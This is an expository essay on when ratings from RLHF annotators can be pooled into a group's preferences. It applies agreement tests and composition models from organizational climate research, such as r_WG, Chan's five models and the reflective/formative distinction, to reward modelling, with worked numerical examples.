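# When Annotator Ratings Can Be Pooled into a Group's Values: Agreement Tests and Composition Models

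## Why averaging people's ratings needs a justification

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people, called annotators or raters, to judge the chatbots' answers, and then train the chatbots towards the answers judged better. Annotators often disagree. Developers usually respond by pooling the ratings, which means averaging them or fitting one statistical model to all of them, and treat the result as the preference of a group, such as "users", a country or people in general. Psychologists who studied workplaces faced the same problem in the 1970s and 1980s. They wanted to use individual employees' questionnaires to describe an organization, and they argued for years about when that was justified.

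Suppose a developer shows two answers to 36 annotators in one country. Twenty-two choose answer A and 14 choose answer B, and the developer reports that users in that country prefer A. Panels of this size are realistic. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a study of how the public wants chatbots to behave, recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, which leaves an average of about 37 in each of the other countries. OpenAI made no claims about national preferences from these numbers, and warned that the pool was small and that requiring participants to read English had skewed it.

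One problem with the developer's report is sampling error. Even if the 36 were a random sample, a 61% share has a margin of error from roughly 45% to 77%, so B might be the more popular answer. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) needed at least 300 people per country for samples that matched the census, and could get them only for Britain and the United States.

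Surveying more people does not by itself show that they agree. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from five countries and found substantial differences in preference within each country. Suppose the developer could ask everyone in a country, and 61% chose A. It would then be true that most users chose A. "Users in this country prefer A" could mean only that, or it could mean that the country has a common outlook that shows up in its members' answers. The stronger reading needs evidence that the members agree, which an average does not provide. The developer lacks a composition model, a statement of how members' scores make up a property of the group.

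### From comparisons to a reward model

Developers use most of these judgments to train a reward model, a program that scores how good an answer to a question is. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three stages. Annotators first compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers then train a reward model to predict those choices. Finally, they adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

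The Bradley-Terry model usually supplies the link between choices and scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores, or rewards, of the two answers. If the scores are equal, a rater has a 50% chance of picking A. The chance rises to 73% if A is one point ahead and 88% if it is two points ahead. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. With a single pair, this can be done by hand. If raters chose one answer 22 times and the other 14 times, the gap is ln(22/14), or about 0.45, because that gap gives the first answer a 61% chance of being picked, which matches its share of the 36 choices.

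The formula has no term for the person choosing. The standard fit uses one reward function for all raters, giving each answer a single score, and treats every departure from that score as chance. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) explicitly states the assumption that all annotators are identical and that the noise is the same in every comparison.

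Suppose that in a lukewarm country, each of the 36 annotators leans slightly towards A and would pick it 61% of the time. In a divided country, 22 annotators would always pick A and 14 would always pick B. If the lukewarm country's choices split as expected, the developer records 22 against 14 in both countries and fits the same gap of 0.45. Asking everyone a second time would distinguish the countries only if the developer tracked who gave each answer, and the standard fit ignores that information. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a similar result by Qin and colleagues, which shows that when annotators differ, pairwise choices alone cannot identify the spread of their preferences, and researchers need rankings of three or more answers.

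In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call the rater's identity "hidden context", meaning something that affects the choices but isn't given to the reward model. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students lose information they need to see how they could afford college.

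Some versions of the model assign each annotator a reliability number and give less weight to inconsistent annotators. But they keep a single set of scores for everybody, so a rater with different values can look careless.

Ghafouri and colleagues think the standard fit still works tolerably well when annotators understand the question in the same way, hold stable views and can express them through the task. Disagreement is then mostly random error, which averaging removes. They expect many comparisons with a clear difference in quality to meet these conditions. Value-laden questions are harder, and using the standard fit on them amounts to making a choice on the group's behalf. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes reward modelling as an implicit form of social choice, the process of combining many people's preferences into one decision.

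### How climate research met the problem

Organizational climate is roughly what a workplace is like for the people in it, including how fair the pay seems, how friendly colleagues are, and how much supervisors support them. Researchers wanted to describe the organization, but they measured climate with questionnaires, which record what individual employees perceive. The kind of thing a number describes is called its level of analysis. Maria's rating of 4 out of 5 for her office's fairness is at the level of the person, while the office's average of 3.6 is at the level of the office.

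The psychologist Lawrence James wrote in *Organizational Climate* (1982) that climate theory starts from individual perceptions, and that an average of them may describe a climate if the members share those perceptions. Reviewers of the field generally accepted this but disagreed on how much sharing was enough. One proposal required nearly perfect agreement. Another required only that organizations differ from each other by a statistically significant amount, but James objected that a trivial degree of agreement would pass this test in a large sample.

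The evidence was reported as shares of variance, which is the average squared distance of ratings from their mean. The ratings 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 have a variance of zero, while 1, 1, 3, 5, 5 have the same mean and a variance of 3.2. If people in the same organization see it similarly and organizations differ, most of the variance in individual answers lies between organizations. But most of the variance was usually within organizations. In a survey of the literature, *Aggregation Bias in Estimates of Perceptual Agreement* (James, 1981) reported estimates of agreement between 0 and 0.50, with a median of about 0.12.

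Drexler's 1977 study, near the top of that range, had an outsized influence on later work. Drexler used data from 6,996 people in 21 organizations and reported that organizational membership accounted for 42% of the variance in climate. In 1980, Schneider, Parkington and Buxton cited the study for the claim that agreement in perceptions "has been demonstrated empirically".

James noticed that Drexler's 42% was a share of the variance among workgroup means, not among individual people's answers. Drexler had averaged the answers within each of 1,256 workgroups before calculating how much of the variance lay between organizations, which removed the disagreement inside each workgroup.

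Averaging can greatly increase the share of variance that lies between organizations, as a made-up example shows. Organization P has two workgroups of two people. The people in one answer 1 and 5, and those in the other answer 2 and 4. Organization Q also has two workgroups of two people, and the people in each answer 3 and 5. Both workgroup means are 3 in P and 4 in Q, so 100% of the variance among the means lies between the organizations, compared with 12.5% of the variance among the eight individual answers.

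Drexler's 42% is the share of variance among workgroup means that lies between organizations. Multiplying it by the share of individual variance that lies between workgroups gives the corrected figure, the share of individual variance that lies between organizations. Drexler's article did not report the between-workgroup share, so James took it from a 1975 study with unusually high values. That study's median, 0.325, reduces the 42% to about 14%, and its highest value, 0.504, reduces it to 21%.

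James also tried another route, the Spearman-Brown formula, which relates the reliability of one rater, R, to that of an average of k raters:

Reliability of the average = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

Drexler's workgroups had 5.57 members on average. If 0.42 is the reliability of their means, a single member's answer has a reliability of about 0.12, which matches the rest of the literature at the time. These figures are estimates, because James did not reanalyze Drexler's raw answers, and he acknowledged that only a reanalysis could show the exact size of the bias. The direction of the bias is certain, because the second factor can't exceed one.

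### Agreement and reliability

Within-group agreement is how close members' ratings of the same thing are to one another. The reliability of a group mean is how consistently the averages separate one group from another. Either can be high while the other is low, but they are easy to confuse because averages are steadier than single answers.

Suppose that 60% of raters in one country give an answer 5 points and 40% give it 1, while in another country the proportions are reversed. With a thousand raters in each, the averages of 3.4 and 2.6 would almost certainly fall in the same order if the survey were repeated, so they are reliable. Yet in both countries, 40% of raters hold the opposite view from the majority.

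James gave an example of the reverse, in which two workplaces have 20 people each and nearly everyone gives ratings close to the middle of a five-point scale. The averages are 3.00 and 3.05. Agreement is high, but the reliability estimate is zero because the workplaces do not really differ.

Tinsley and Weiss had already distinguished reliability from agreement in *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments*, but James still used the two words almost interchangeably. Critics later objected that r_WG, an index of agreement that James and colleagues had proposed, did not fit the classical theory of reliability. Kozlowski and Hattrup replied that the critics had failed to separate consensus among raters from consistency.

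The same gap appears in current annotation studies, which usually average ratings to compare answers rather than groups. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), single annotators' grades have a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.571, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is below the level Krippendorff treats as reliable, but the panel means have a reliability of 0.802, which counts as good. The higher figure is a reason to trust the panel mean as a stable number, but it isn't evidence that the annotators see things alike. James had made the same point by using the Spearman-Brown formula to show that if one rater's reliability is 0.30, the mean of five raters has a reliability of 0.68, even though the raters agree with each other no more than before.

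*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows even more clearly how much an average can hide. Seven annotators compared 60 pairs of short stories, one from a model trained to reason step by step and the other from a model without that training. The reasoning models won 55.2% of the votes, but agreement between annotators was barely above chance (alpha = 0.07), and individual annotators chose the reasoning model anywhere from 37% to 80% of the time. Checks on the quality of their work suggested that they differed in taste and weren't being careless. The panel was very small, but hardly any of its members chose the reasoning model at a rate close to the 55% average.

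OpenAI researchers met a milder form of this problem in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which scored chatbot answers against criteria written largely by the public. To test the scores, they averaged raters' rank positions into one "crowd" ranking for each question. The scores agreed with the crowd ranking on about 75% of pairs of answers, but predicted individual raters' choices only a little over 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Quoting only the first figure would make the method look closer to people's preferences than it is.

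### The ecological fallacy

Reading Drexler's 42% as a fact about individuals is an ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring something about individuals from group averages. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from content moderation. White annotators may on average be more likely to label African-American English as toxic, but it does not follow that any particular white annotator will.

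They also tested how much group membership helps predict an individual's ratings. Their data contained 111,780 judgments by 5,002 annotators of whether online comments were toxic. One model learned each annotator's habits separately. Another added components shared by annotators of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. A control version assigned annotators to random groups of the same sizes. The model with real groups did not predict ratings significantly better than the individual model or the version with random groups.

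This does not show that groups are alike, because the comparison model already had each person's past judgments, and group membership might well help where those are missing. Still, *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports a compatible result, that large language models could not reliably reproduce annotators' judgments from demographic details alone. For the developer with 36 annotators, even a real national difference in averages would be weak grounds for assuming that the next user from that country wants answer A.

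### How far the transfer to annotation has been studied

Annotation researchers have borrowed individual statistical measures from research on organizational climate. *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (2024) applies a variant of r_WG to ratings of comments in online debates and finds weak to moderate agreement. *CWF* (2026) studies AI-assisted popular science writing and uses r_WG and a reliability coefficient to support treating reader groups' average ratings as evaluation scores, but neither study trains a reward model.

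Ghafouri and colleagues come closer. Drawing on survey research and psychometrics, they argue that RLHF developers should establish whether a response expresses a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with others. In their data, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. But they focus mainly on whether each answer is valid, and perfectly sincere and consistent annotators could still be as divided as the 22 and the 14.

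No published study appears to have applied the full set of climate tests to a reward model. Doing so would mean extrapolating from employees to annotators, who differ in important ways. Employees describe a workplace they share and discuss with each other, while annotators in one country may have little else in common and are often asked about their own taste.

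## Deciding what the group score is meant to represent

The developer's 36 annotators gave answer A a 61% share. That number could represent the average taste of people in the country, a taste they have in common, their idea of what is normal there, or how divided they are. In *Functional Relations Among Constructs in the Same Content Domain at Different Levels*, Chan (1998) sorted the ways of deriving a group property from members' scores into five composition models. Each model links a definition of the group property to the evidence that would support it. The models are ideal types, and one study may use several.

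The choice of what the group score represents matters a lot, as a made-up example shows. Three panels of six people use a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always) to rate how acceptable it is for a chatbot to tell users bluntly that their business plan will fail.

| Panel | Ratings | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| United | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Scattered | 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 1.67 |
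| Split | 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 | 3 | 4 |

### Five composition models

In an additive model, the group score is the sum or average of the members' scores, however far apart those scores are, so all three panels score 3. Using an additive model requires evidence that the average is valid, meaning that it measures what the researcher says it measures. In Chan's climate example, a researcher averages employees' perceptions within each organization and then checks whether the averages are related to the organizations' performance. A developer could similarly report users' average rating of blunt answers and show that it predicts how often new users from the same population complain about such answers.

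A direct consensus model defines the group property as something the members agree on, so the researcher has to establish agreement before averaging. In the climate version, the researcher calculates an index such as r_WG for each organization and uses the average only if agreement is high enough. The united panel would score 3, the split panel would get no score, and the scattered panel would probably get none either, depending on the cutoff. Chan also asks for evidence that the averages are valid, because people can agree on answers to a badly designed question. In annotation, this model fits the claim that people in a country share a preference for tactful answers. Each annotator reports a personal view, and the developer tests whether those views are close together.

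A referent-shift consensus model also requires agreement, but the question is about the group. The climate researcher asks employees how their colleagues see the workplace instead of how they see it themselves. An employee who finds the office friendly may believe that most colleagues find it hostile. Chan gives another example from research on teams, where "I am confident that I can perform this task" becomes a statement about what "my team" can do. Averaging the answers to the original statement gives the members' average confidence in themselves, which could be high even if they all expect the team to fail. A developer using this model would ask annotators how acceptable most people in their country find blunt feedback. The six members of the split panel might all answer 2, agreeing about the local norm even though their own tastes differ.

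In a dispersion model, the spread of the answers is itself the group score. Organizational climate researchers use this model for climate strength, the degree to which employees see their workplace the same way, and may test whether organizations with stronger climates perform better. An annotation researcher would use it to claim that one country is more divided than another about blunt answers. A difference in variance alone does not establish this. The researcher also needs a theory of what the spread means, and evidence that it relates to other things as the theory predicts. Chan warns that people from two cultures may use the same rating scale differently, which would produce a difference in variance even if they were equally divided.

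A dispersion model also requires answers with a single peak. The split panel's answers have two, so their variance of 4 may reflect two subgroups with strong views rather than one group with a weak common view. In that case, a developer would have to study each subgroup separately.

Dispersion models need ratings on a scale or answers to several questions. With a single choice between A and B, the share who choose A already determines the spread. If 61% choose A, the variance is 0.61 × 0.39, or about 0.24, regardless of the country.

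Process models describe how a property develops. In Chan's example, an employee starts with unrelated beliefs about separate safety practices, and these gradually merge into one overall belief about safety. An organization develops a safety climate in a parallel way, as its employees move from disagreement to agreement. Agreement among employees is the organization's counterpart to correlation among one employee's beliefs. The researcher has to find such a counterpart for every important part of the individual process and show that the theory holds at both levels. There is no simple formula for doing this, and Chan thought the model needed further work. If a panel discusses hard cases every week, a developer might use a process model to support a claim that the panel forms a policy much as a single annotator does. The model is of little use for a batch of ratings that strangers completed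 once.

Only the direct consensus and referent-shift models require agreement before ratings can be combined into a group score. An additive model ignores the spread of the ratings, a dispersion model measures it, and a process model may track it over time. Ratings with low agreement can therefore still be useful. Chan suggests that a researcher who finds agreement in some groups but not in others could study that variation instead of abandoning the data. A developer could do the same, but would also have to change the claim. If agreement is low, relabelling the score as additive doesn't justify saying that the country's people share a preference.

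### Whether a group without agreement has a climate

The additive and direct consensus models come from a dispute about what an organizational climate is. In 1974, James and Allan Jones distinguished psychological climate, which is one person's perception of the workplace, from organizational climate. In *Organizational Climate and Culture*, a history of the field, Schneider, González-Romá and colleagues (2017) credit them with giving researchers a shared vocabulary. They also note that researchers often forget the 1974 article's advice to check perceptions against objective measures before treating those perceptions as facts about the organization.

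James later held that a group has a climate only if its members share perceptions, including perceptions of what the workplace means to each of them. Suppose half the employees in an office see their supervisor's frequent checks as support, and the other half see them as distrust. On James's view, the office has no climate of support, and an average halfway between the two views would not describe one.

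Glick (1985), in *Conceptualizing and Measuring Organizational and Psychological Climate*, argued that the unit of theory should be the organization for organizational climate and the individual for psychological climate. As Chan explains this position, every organization has a climate that is high or low on various dimensions, whether or not employees agree about it, just as a room has a temperature even if six cheap thermometers give different readings. Disagreement comes from random error and bias in individuals' reports, which make the measurement less accurate.

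The two views imply different remedies for disagreement. Suppose ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation, a measure of their typical distance from the mean, of 1.2. With a random sample of 36 people, the standard error of the average is 1.2/√36, or 0.2. With 144 people it falls to 0.1. If the disagreement is random error, as Glick's view allows, the larger sample measures the climate twice as precisely. On James's view the larger sample doesn't help, because the standard deviation is still about 1.2 and people are as far apart as before. (A bias that all the raters share would survive the larger sample on either view.)

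Under James's view, the developer could report a national preference only if annotators agree. Low agreement would indicate that the country has no common preference on that question. Under Glick's view, the developer could report the average as the country's position and treat much of the disagreement as noise, provided that the average proves valid.

Glick's argument applies to annotation only if there is something the 14 dissenting annotators can be wrong about. Employees can misjudge a pay system that exists whatever they think of it, and annotators can overlook a threat in a chatbot's answer. But if the annotators are asked which of two answers they personally prefer, the 14 aren't mistaken about anything. The argument therefore applies reasonably well to judgments about what an answer contains, but poorly to judgments of taste.

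James's requirement has critics too. In *Are the costs worth the benefits?*, Kessler argues that climate researchers rely too heavily on sharedness. Aggregation treats differences between individuals as random error and assumes that all employees face the same social situation. These problems remain even when a group passes an agreement test. If 33 of 36 annotators give nearly the same rating, the average may represent a shared view, but it also hides the ratings of three people who may have had good reasons to differ.

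### Reflective and formative properties

Nijstad, Homan and colleagues (2025), in *Data Aggregation in Team Research*, offer a more general rule for when agreement matters, based on the direction of causation. A reflective construct is a team property that researchers assume causes the members' answers. If a team has a tense climate, its members should all notice and report the tension, apart from errors. A formative construct is a property that researchers compute from the members, such as the diversity of their personalities. No team property causes the members' personalities, so researchers have no reason to expect the members to be alike.

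When a member drops out, the measurement of a reflective construct becomes less precise, but it still measures the same thing because members are in principle interchangeable. With a formative construct, losing a member changes the property itself. For example, a team's average age rises if its youngest person leaves, even though everyone reported their age correctly.

Nijstad and colleagues examined 104 papers on teams published in five leading journals from 2016 to 2020. The papers contained 301 variables that researchers had aggregated from individuals to teams, of which 194 were reflective and 107 formative. The reflective variables were mostly team processes, shared states such as cohesion, and features of the team's situation. Just over half of the formative variables described team composition. Nijstad and colleagues require sufficient agreement among members for reflective constructs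 but not for formative ones.

Researchers often calculated reflective and formative scores the same way. They used an ordinary average for 191 of the 194 reflective constructs and for 40 of the 67 formative constructs whose definitions did not specify a method of calculation. Likewise, the fact that a developer averaged ratings does not show what the average represents. Nijstad and colleagues say that whether a construct is reflective or formative depends on how researchers theorize the variable and not on its statistical properties. High agreement would therefore not by itself make a score reflective, just as 36 people may all happen to be right-handed without belonging to a right-handed culture.

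Most annotators had their preferences before a developer recruited them. Nijstad and colleagues always treat characteristics that predate a team as formative, which suggests that an average of personal preferences is formative by default. A developer would need to explain how something the group shares, such as a national norm, shaped the answers before calling the average reflective.

This distinction also makes the additive model ambiguous. Chan's example of an additive construct is Glick's account of climate, in which an organization has a real climate that employees report with error. That looks reflective by Nijstad and colleagues' definition, and very low agreement would then suggest that the measurement is too noisy or the theory is wrong. Agreement is entirely unnecessary only when the score is a plain summary that assumes no common cause behind the answers.

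If the group score is only a summary, researchers instead need to justify the formula. Nijstad and colleagues advise choosing it based on how members affect the outcome. If a team can only work as fast as its slowest member, the lowest score predicts its performance better than the average. Suppose six annotators rate how distressing an answer is, and five give it a 1 while one gives it a 5. The average is about 1.7 and the maximum is 5. Neither is a more accurate measure of the group, because they measure different things. The average suits a developer who wants to know how distressing the answer is overall, while the maximum suits one who wants to avoid seriously distressing anyone.

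### Why the developer is asking annotators

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) takes a philosophical approach and asks why annotators' judgments should count at all. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment, provide evidence, or exercise authority. How much their agreement matters depends on which role they have.

Under the extension model, annotators try to answer as the designers would if they had time to judge every case. In their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own judgments as a soft cutoff when selecting annotators. Coyne thinks agreement among annotators and agreement with the designers' labels are both suitable checks here. Agreement with the designers is the more direct check, since annotators could all misread an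 instruction in the same way. Neither is much evidence of the values held in the annotators' country, because the designers chose annotators who judged as they did.

Under the evidence model, the importance of agreement depends on what the evidence is about. If annotators are checking whether a chatbot has given the correct dose of a medicine, there is a correct answer, and agreement suggests that they have found it, though they may all have learned the same mistake. If they are providing evidence about what a population prefers, Coyne advises against using agreement to validate their answers, because disagreement may be what the developer needs to find out. For the same reason, Coyne recommends keeping the proportions, so the 36 annotators' result should enter the training data as 61% for A rather than as a simple win.

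Under the authority model, annotators' decisions count because of who the annotators are, as a representative assembly's votes do. Coyne suggests this model for politically controversial matters, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Who won is a factual question, but whether a chatbot should refuse to answer it is partly a matter of democratic legitimacy. Members of an assembly can settle an issue without agreeing about it, so Coyne doesn't think their votes should be tested for agreement.

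Annotators may not know which of these roles they have. OpenAI told the InstructGPT annotators to ensure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that an annotator could interpret this according to company policy, their own views or the community's standards. This confusion may partly explain why agreement in RLHF studies is often low. If so, some of the disagreement arises because annotators are answering different questions, and it is not evidence of whether their values differ.

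Coyne treats offensiveness as a standard made up of what a community believes, and advises against testing agreement. This advice is sound if a developer only wants to estimate how many people find a word offensive, and removing dissenters would distort that estimate. But the advice conflicts with James's position when the developer wants to report that the community has a standard for the word. If half the community finds the word offensive and half does not, the developer has learned the proportion but cannot claim that a community standard exists. That claim requires agreement for the same reason that James's climates do.

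### What an average shows when people disagree

An additive average needs no agreement if it is used only as a summary, like average household income. It can mislead when a developer describes it as what the average user wants. In the split panel, the average is 3, but nobody chose 3. The phrase "average member" does not remove the problem. Nijstad and colleagues mention interest in the "average group member" as a reason to use a direct consensus model, which requires agreement.

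Kozlowski and Klein, in *A Multilevel Approach to Theory and Research in Organizations*, object to such averages more generally. They warn against "blind aggregation" and write that without consensus within the group, means are "equifinal, ambiguous, and questionable" representations of group properties. "Equifinal" means that different starting points give the same result, as when the united, scattered and split panels all average 3. They raise this objection when discussing properties that depend on the pattern of differences among members, and they accept a mean for these properties if a measure of spread accompanies it. Nijstad and colleagues are more permissive and accept an average on its own where there is a theoretical reason for it, for example when a team's result depends on the average of its members' efforts.

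Whether an average is good enough therefore depends on its use. If a developer wants to forecast the total number of complaints, and each extra point on the scale reduces complaints by the same amount, the average contains all the necessary information. A reward model, by contrast, shapes the answers that individual users receive, and a user who dislikes blunt feedback gains nothing when another user enjoys it. A developer who aims to maximize total satisfaction across users would have a reason to use the average, but that aim is a moral premise, and using the average this way also assumes that one person's 5 represents as much satisfaction as another's.

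An average also does not give anyone the right to decide how a chatbot behaves. Suppose a contractor hires 36 freelance annotators because they are available, and all of them choose A. Despite their agreement, they have no authority over other users. If 36 people drawn at random from the public instead voted 22 to 14 for A, after the developer had promised to follow the result, they would have a much stronger claim to have decided the matter, even though they agreed much less.

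Coyne bases that claim on the annotators being a random or representative sample of the population and on the designers consenting to the annotators' authority. This consent is seldom explicit. Majority rule is a common starting point for counting the votes. It is easier to defend when the losing side has other chances to win, though some philosophers doubt that it binds the minority even then.

Coyne also describes the risk of a company claiming this authority without meeting the conditions. If its own staff select the annotators and overrule them, but it presents the chatbot's behaviour as the public's decision, the public may seem responsible for any harm even though the company kept control. Publishing a high agreement score would not correct that impression and might strengthen it.

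### Matching the claim to the evidence

Wallace et al. (2016) explain in *Change the Referent* that team researchers normally give both a theoretical reason for their composition model and empirical support for aggregating. The table below applies that practice to annotation. The first five claims use Chan's models, and the last three come from Coyne's account of what annotators are for. Neither Chan nor Coyne combines the two, and the annotation examples are inferences from their work.

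| Intended claim | Composition model | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| "The average rating in this population is 3." | Additive, as a plain summary | A representative sample with a margin of error, a reason for using the average, and evidence that it is valid for its purpose. Agreement is unnecessary. |
| "People in this country share a preference for A." | Direct consensus | Agreement among people reporting their own preferences, a reason to think the preference is common to the group, and evidence that the average is valid. |
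| "People in this country regard A as the norm." | Referent-shift consensus | Agreement among people describing the country's norm, and evidence that the average is valid. |
| "This country is more divided about A than that one." | Dispersion | A definition of division, answers with a single peak, similar use of the scale in both countries, and evidence that the measure of spread is valid. |
| "This panel develops a policy as an individual annotator does." | Process | A group counterpart for each important part of the individual process, and evidence for the theory at both levels. |
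| "Annotators applied our policy correctly." | None, since the standard belongs to the designers | Agreement with the designers' own labels, with agreement among annotators as a further check. |
| "This answer is factually correct." | None, since the claim is about a fact | Annotators with relevant knowledge. Agreement supports the claim but does not prove it. |
| "The public has decided that the chatbot should do A." | None is sufficient | Random or representative selection, the developer's consent to follow the result, and a fair voting rule. Agreement is unnecessary. |

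## Checking whether the raters form a group

Suppose 33 of the 36 annotators had chosen answer A. Like the 36 right-handed people, they might agree without the agreement being a fact about their country, so the developer would still need to explain why they agreed. Climate researchers who study teams can usually explain agreement because they know several ways team members come to see things alike.

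### Why members of a team tend to agree

The nurses on a hospital ward might all describe it as a place where people can safely admit mistakes. Kozlowski and Klein gather several explanations for such agreement. The nurses work under the same policies and the same manager, so they are describing the same things. They talk to each other and, after an incident, work out together what the manager's reaction meant. The staff may also have grown more alike over the years, because people who would dislike the ward don't apply, don't get hired or soon leave.

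These forces don't always produce agreement. *The Construct of Job Insecurity at Multiple Levels* points out that an organization may apply the same policy differently to different employees, and that people are less likely to see an ambiguous situation alike. Conversation can also polarize colleagues. *Identifying the structure of within‐team variance in ratings of team constructs* (Schmidt, Dunlop and O'Neill, 2024) notes that literature reviews have routinely found substantial differences between teammates' answers, even to questions about the team itself.

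Klein, Buhl Conn and colleagues (2001), in *Is Everyone in Agreement?*, tested what predicts agreement about the work environment. Members agreed more in groups where they interacted more socially and where their jobs depended more on each other. Demographic variety within a group was not significantly related to agreement, which gives some reason to doubt that people of the same age or sex share an outlook. However, demographics may matter more for questions about religion or politics than about a workplace, and a non-significant result doesn't rule out a small effect.

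### How individual views become a group property

Kozlowski and Klein use the word emergence for the process in which interactions amplify what individuals think, feel or do until it becomes a characteristic of the group. On the ward, one nurse might admit an error and escape punishment. Colleagues hear about it and begin to admit their own errors, and a nurse who joins two years later finds an established habit. The interaction need not be face to face, but emergence generally takes time. A new manager can change how individual nurses behave within days, but the nurses take longer to change the character of the ward.

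A group property can emerge through composition, in which members' similar contributions converge and the property means much the same for the group as for the individual. Kozlowski and Klein give the example of a rowing crew, whose members must all supply the same kind and amount of thrust at the same moment. Climate also emerges this way, and an average represents it well because the members hardly differ.

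In compilation, members' different contributions combine into a pattern. A baseball team needs pitchers, fielders and batters, and it can reach the same score through powerful hitting or through several merely good hitters who keep getting on base. Averaging the players' performances would hide how the team scored. Low agreement among members is expected for group properties formed this way.

The same group can have properties of both kinds. Suppose four people check a chatbot's medical answers together. A pharmacist notices a dangerous combination of drugs, which prompts a nurse to ask whether the dose is clear, and a parent then points out that the answer never mentions children. Their individual reports barely overlap, but together they find more problems than any of them would alone. The panel's skill at finding problems is a compilation property. Saying that the four share a preference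 for cautious answers would be a claim about composition, which would require them to agree.

### Three sources of agreement

Nijstad and colleagues advise researchers to explain where they expect agreement or disagreement to come from. They distinguish three sources.

Members of a group may be similar before they join it. The six members of an engineering team may all be introverts because introverts applied for the jobs, or because the manager chose them. Nijstad and colleagues' rule is that a summary of pre-existing individual differences is always formative. This holds even if the manager deliberately selected introverts, because joining a team doesn't change anyone's personality.

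Other similarity comes from shared exposure. Members who have the same leader and deadlines may report the same pressure, and a researcher can then reasonably treat that pressure as a property of the team and the cause of their answers. Exposure can also be uneven. If a leader has favourites, members will describe the leader differently because the leader treats them differently, and averaging their answers would hide this.

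The third source is emergence through interaction. Members come to trust each other when they see that nobody exploits a colleague's weakness. That trust can then make them more willing to speak up. Researchers usually expect members to agree about trust because the group influences them in this way. Interaction can also make people less alike, as when a team settles into leaders and followers.

Kozlowski and Klein count selection among the forces that help a shared climate form, but selection can also make people alike without creating a climate. If the nurses are all calm because anxious ones left, their calmness is a fact about who works on the ward. It may help them see their manager in the same way, but only that shared perception would be a climate.

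### Applying this to annotators

Nijstad and colleagues write about teams, but their distinctions suggest an argument about annotators:

1. Annotators who share a demographic label usually never meet, so their agreement did not emerge from interaction.
2. They are not rating an environment they have in common, so exposure did not produce their agreement either.
3. If neither interaction nor exposure produced the agreement, the annotators were already similar when the developer recruited them.
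4. Similarity that people bring with them is a fact about who they are, and no group property caused it.

It would follow that agreement among annotators does not by itself show that their demographic group has a property such as a common preference.

Ordinary annotation practice mostly fits the claim that annotators never interact. *SIPO* (2025), a study of image-generating models, split 12 annotators into three groups of four to compare 200 pairs of outputs. Each annotator worked alone, "without discussion", and the majority vote in each group became a "group level" decision. This is a sensible way to check whether different sets of annotators give consistent results, but the four people in a group had no more connection to each other than to the other eight annotators.

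Even if the raters had no interaction and no exposure, it doesn't follow that they were already similar, because the annotation task itself could have produced their agreement. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that people often construct preferences on the spot from cues in the context. For example, 33 annotators might choose answer A because its headings make it look more thorough, even if they had no preference beforehand. This possibility doesn't help the developer, since agreement caused by a question's layout is no more a property of the country than chance agreement is.

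The task can also create disagreement. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) examined labels for political texts in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. In every batch, annotators confused "negative" with "neutral" more than any other pair of labels, which the study attributes to indirect criticism in Setswana political speech. Confusion rose across all pairs in later batches, which the study attributes to annotators who had begun to label mechanically and to schedules that had them working at different times. Only the confusion between "negative" and "neutral" is evidence about the language the annotators share.

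### When annotators talk to each other

Some annotators do interact. OpenAI's researchers answered questions from InstructGPT's annotators in a shared chat room, and a 2022 project at Anthropic had a Slack channel for discussing hard cases. Coyne thinks the Slack channel diluted the annotators' judgments with those of the designers. Annotators who come to agree in such a channel may well do so through interaction, but they are partly agreeing with the company.

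Discussion can raise agreement between raters substantially. In *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection* (2025), two researchers labelled 300 sentences from reviews of scientific papers as toxic or not. Their agreement was 0.60 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.92 after they discussed the sentences they disagreed on and adjusted their ratings. They had settled on rules, such as counting a word as assertive and not toxic if removing it would weaken the criticism.

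An earlier round gives some reason to doubt that this reflects an emerging shared standard. Three researchers had already labelled and discussed 50 sentences, and the two with the highest agreement went on to label the 300. The best pair had scored 0.74 before discussing the 50 sentences. If the same pair continued, their agreement on new sentences was lower than it had been before any discussion. Some decline is likely when researchers pick the best of three pairs based on a small sample, so this doesn't show that discussion was useless, but it does suggest that 0.92 mostly describes the sentences they had discussed. High agreement on sentences they had not yet discussed would be better evidence of a shared standard.

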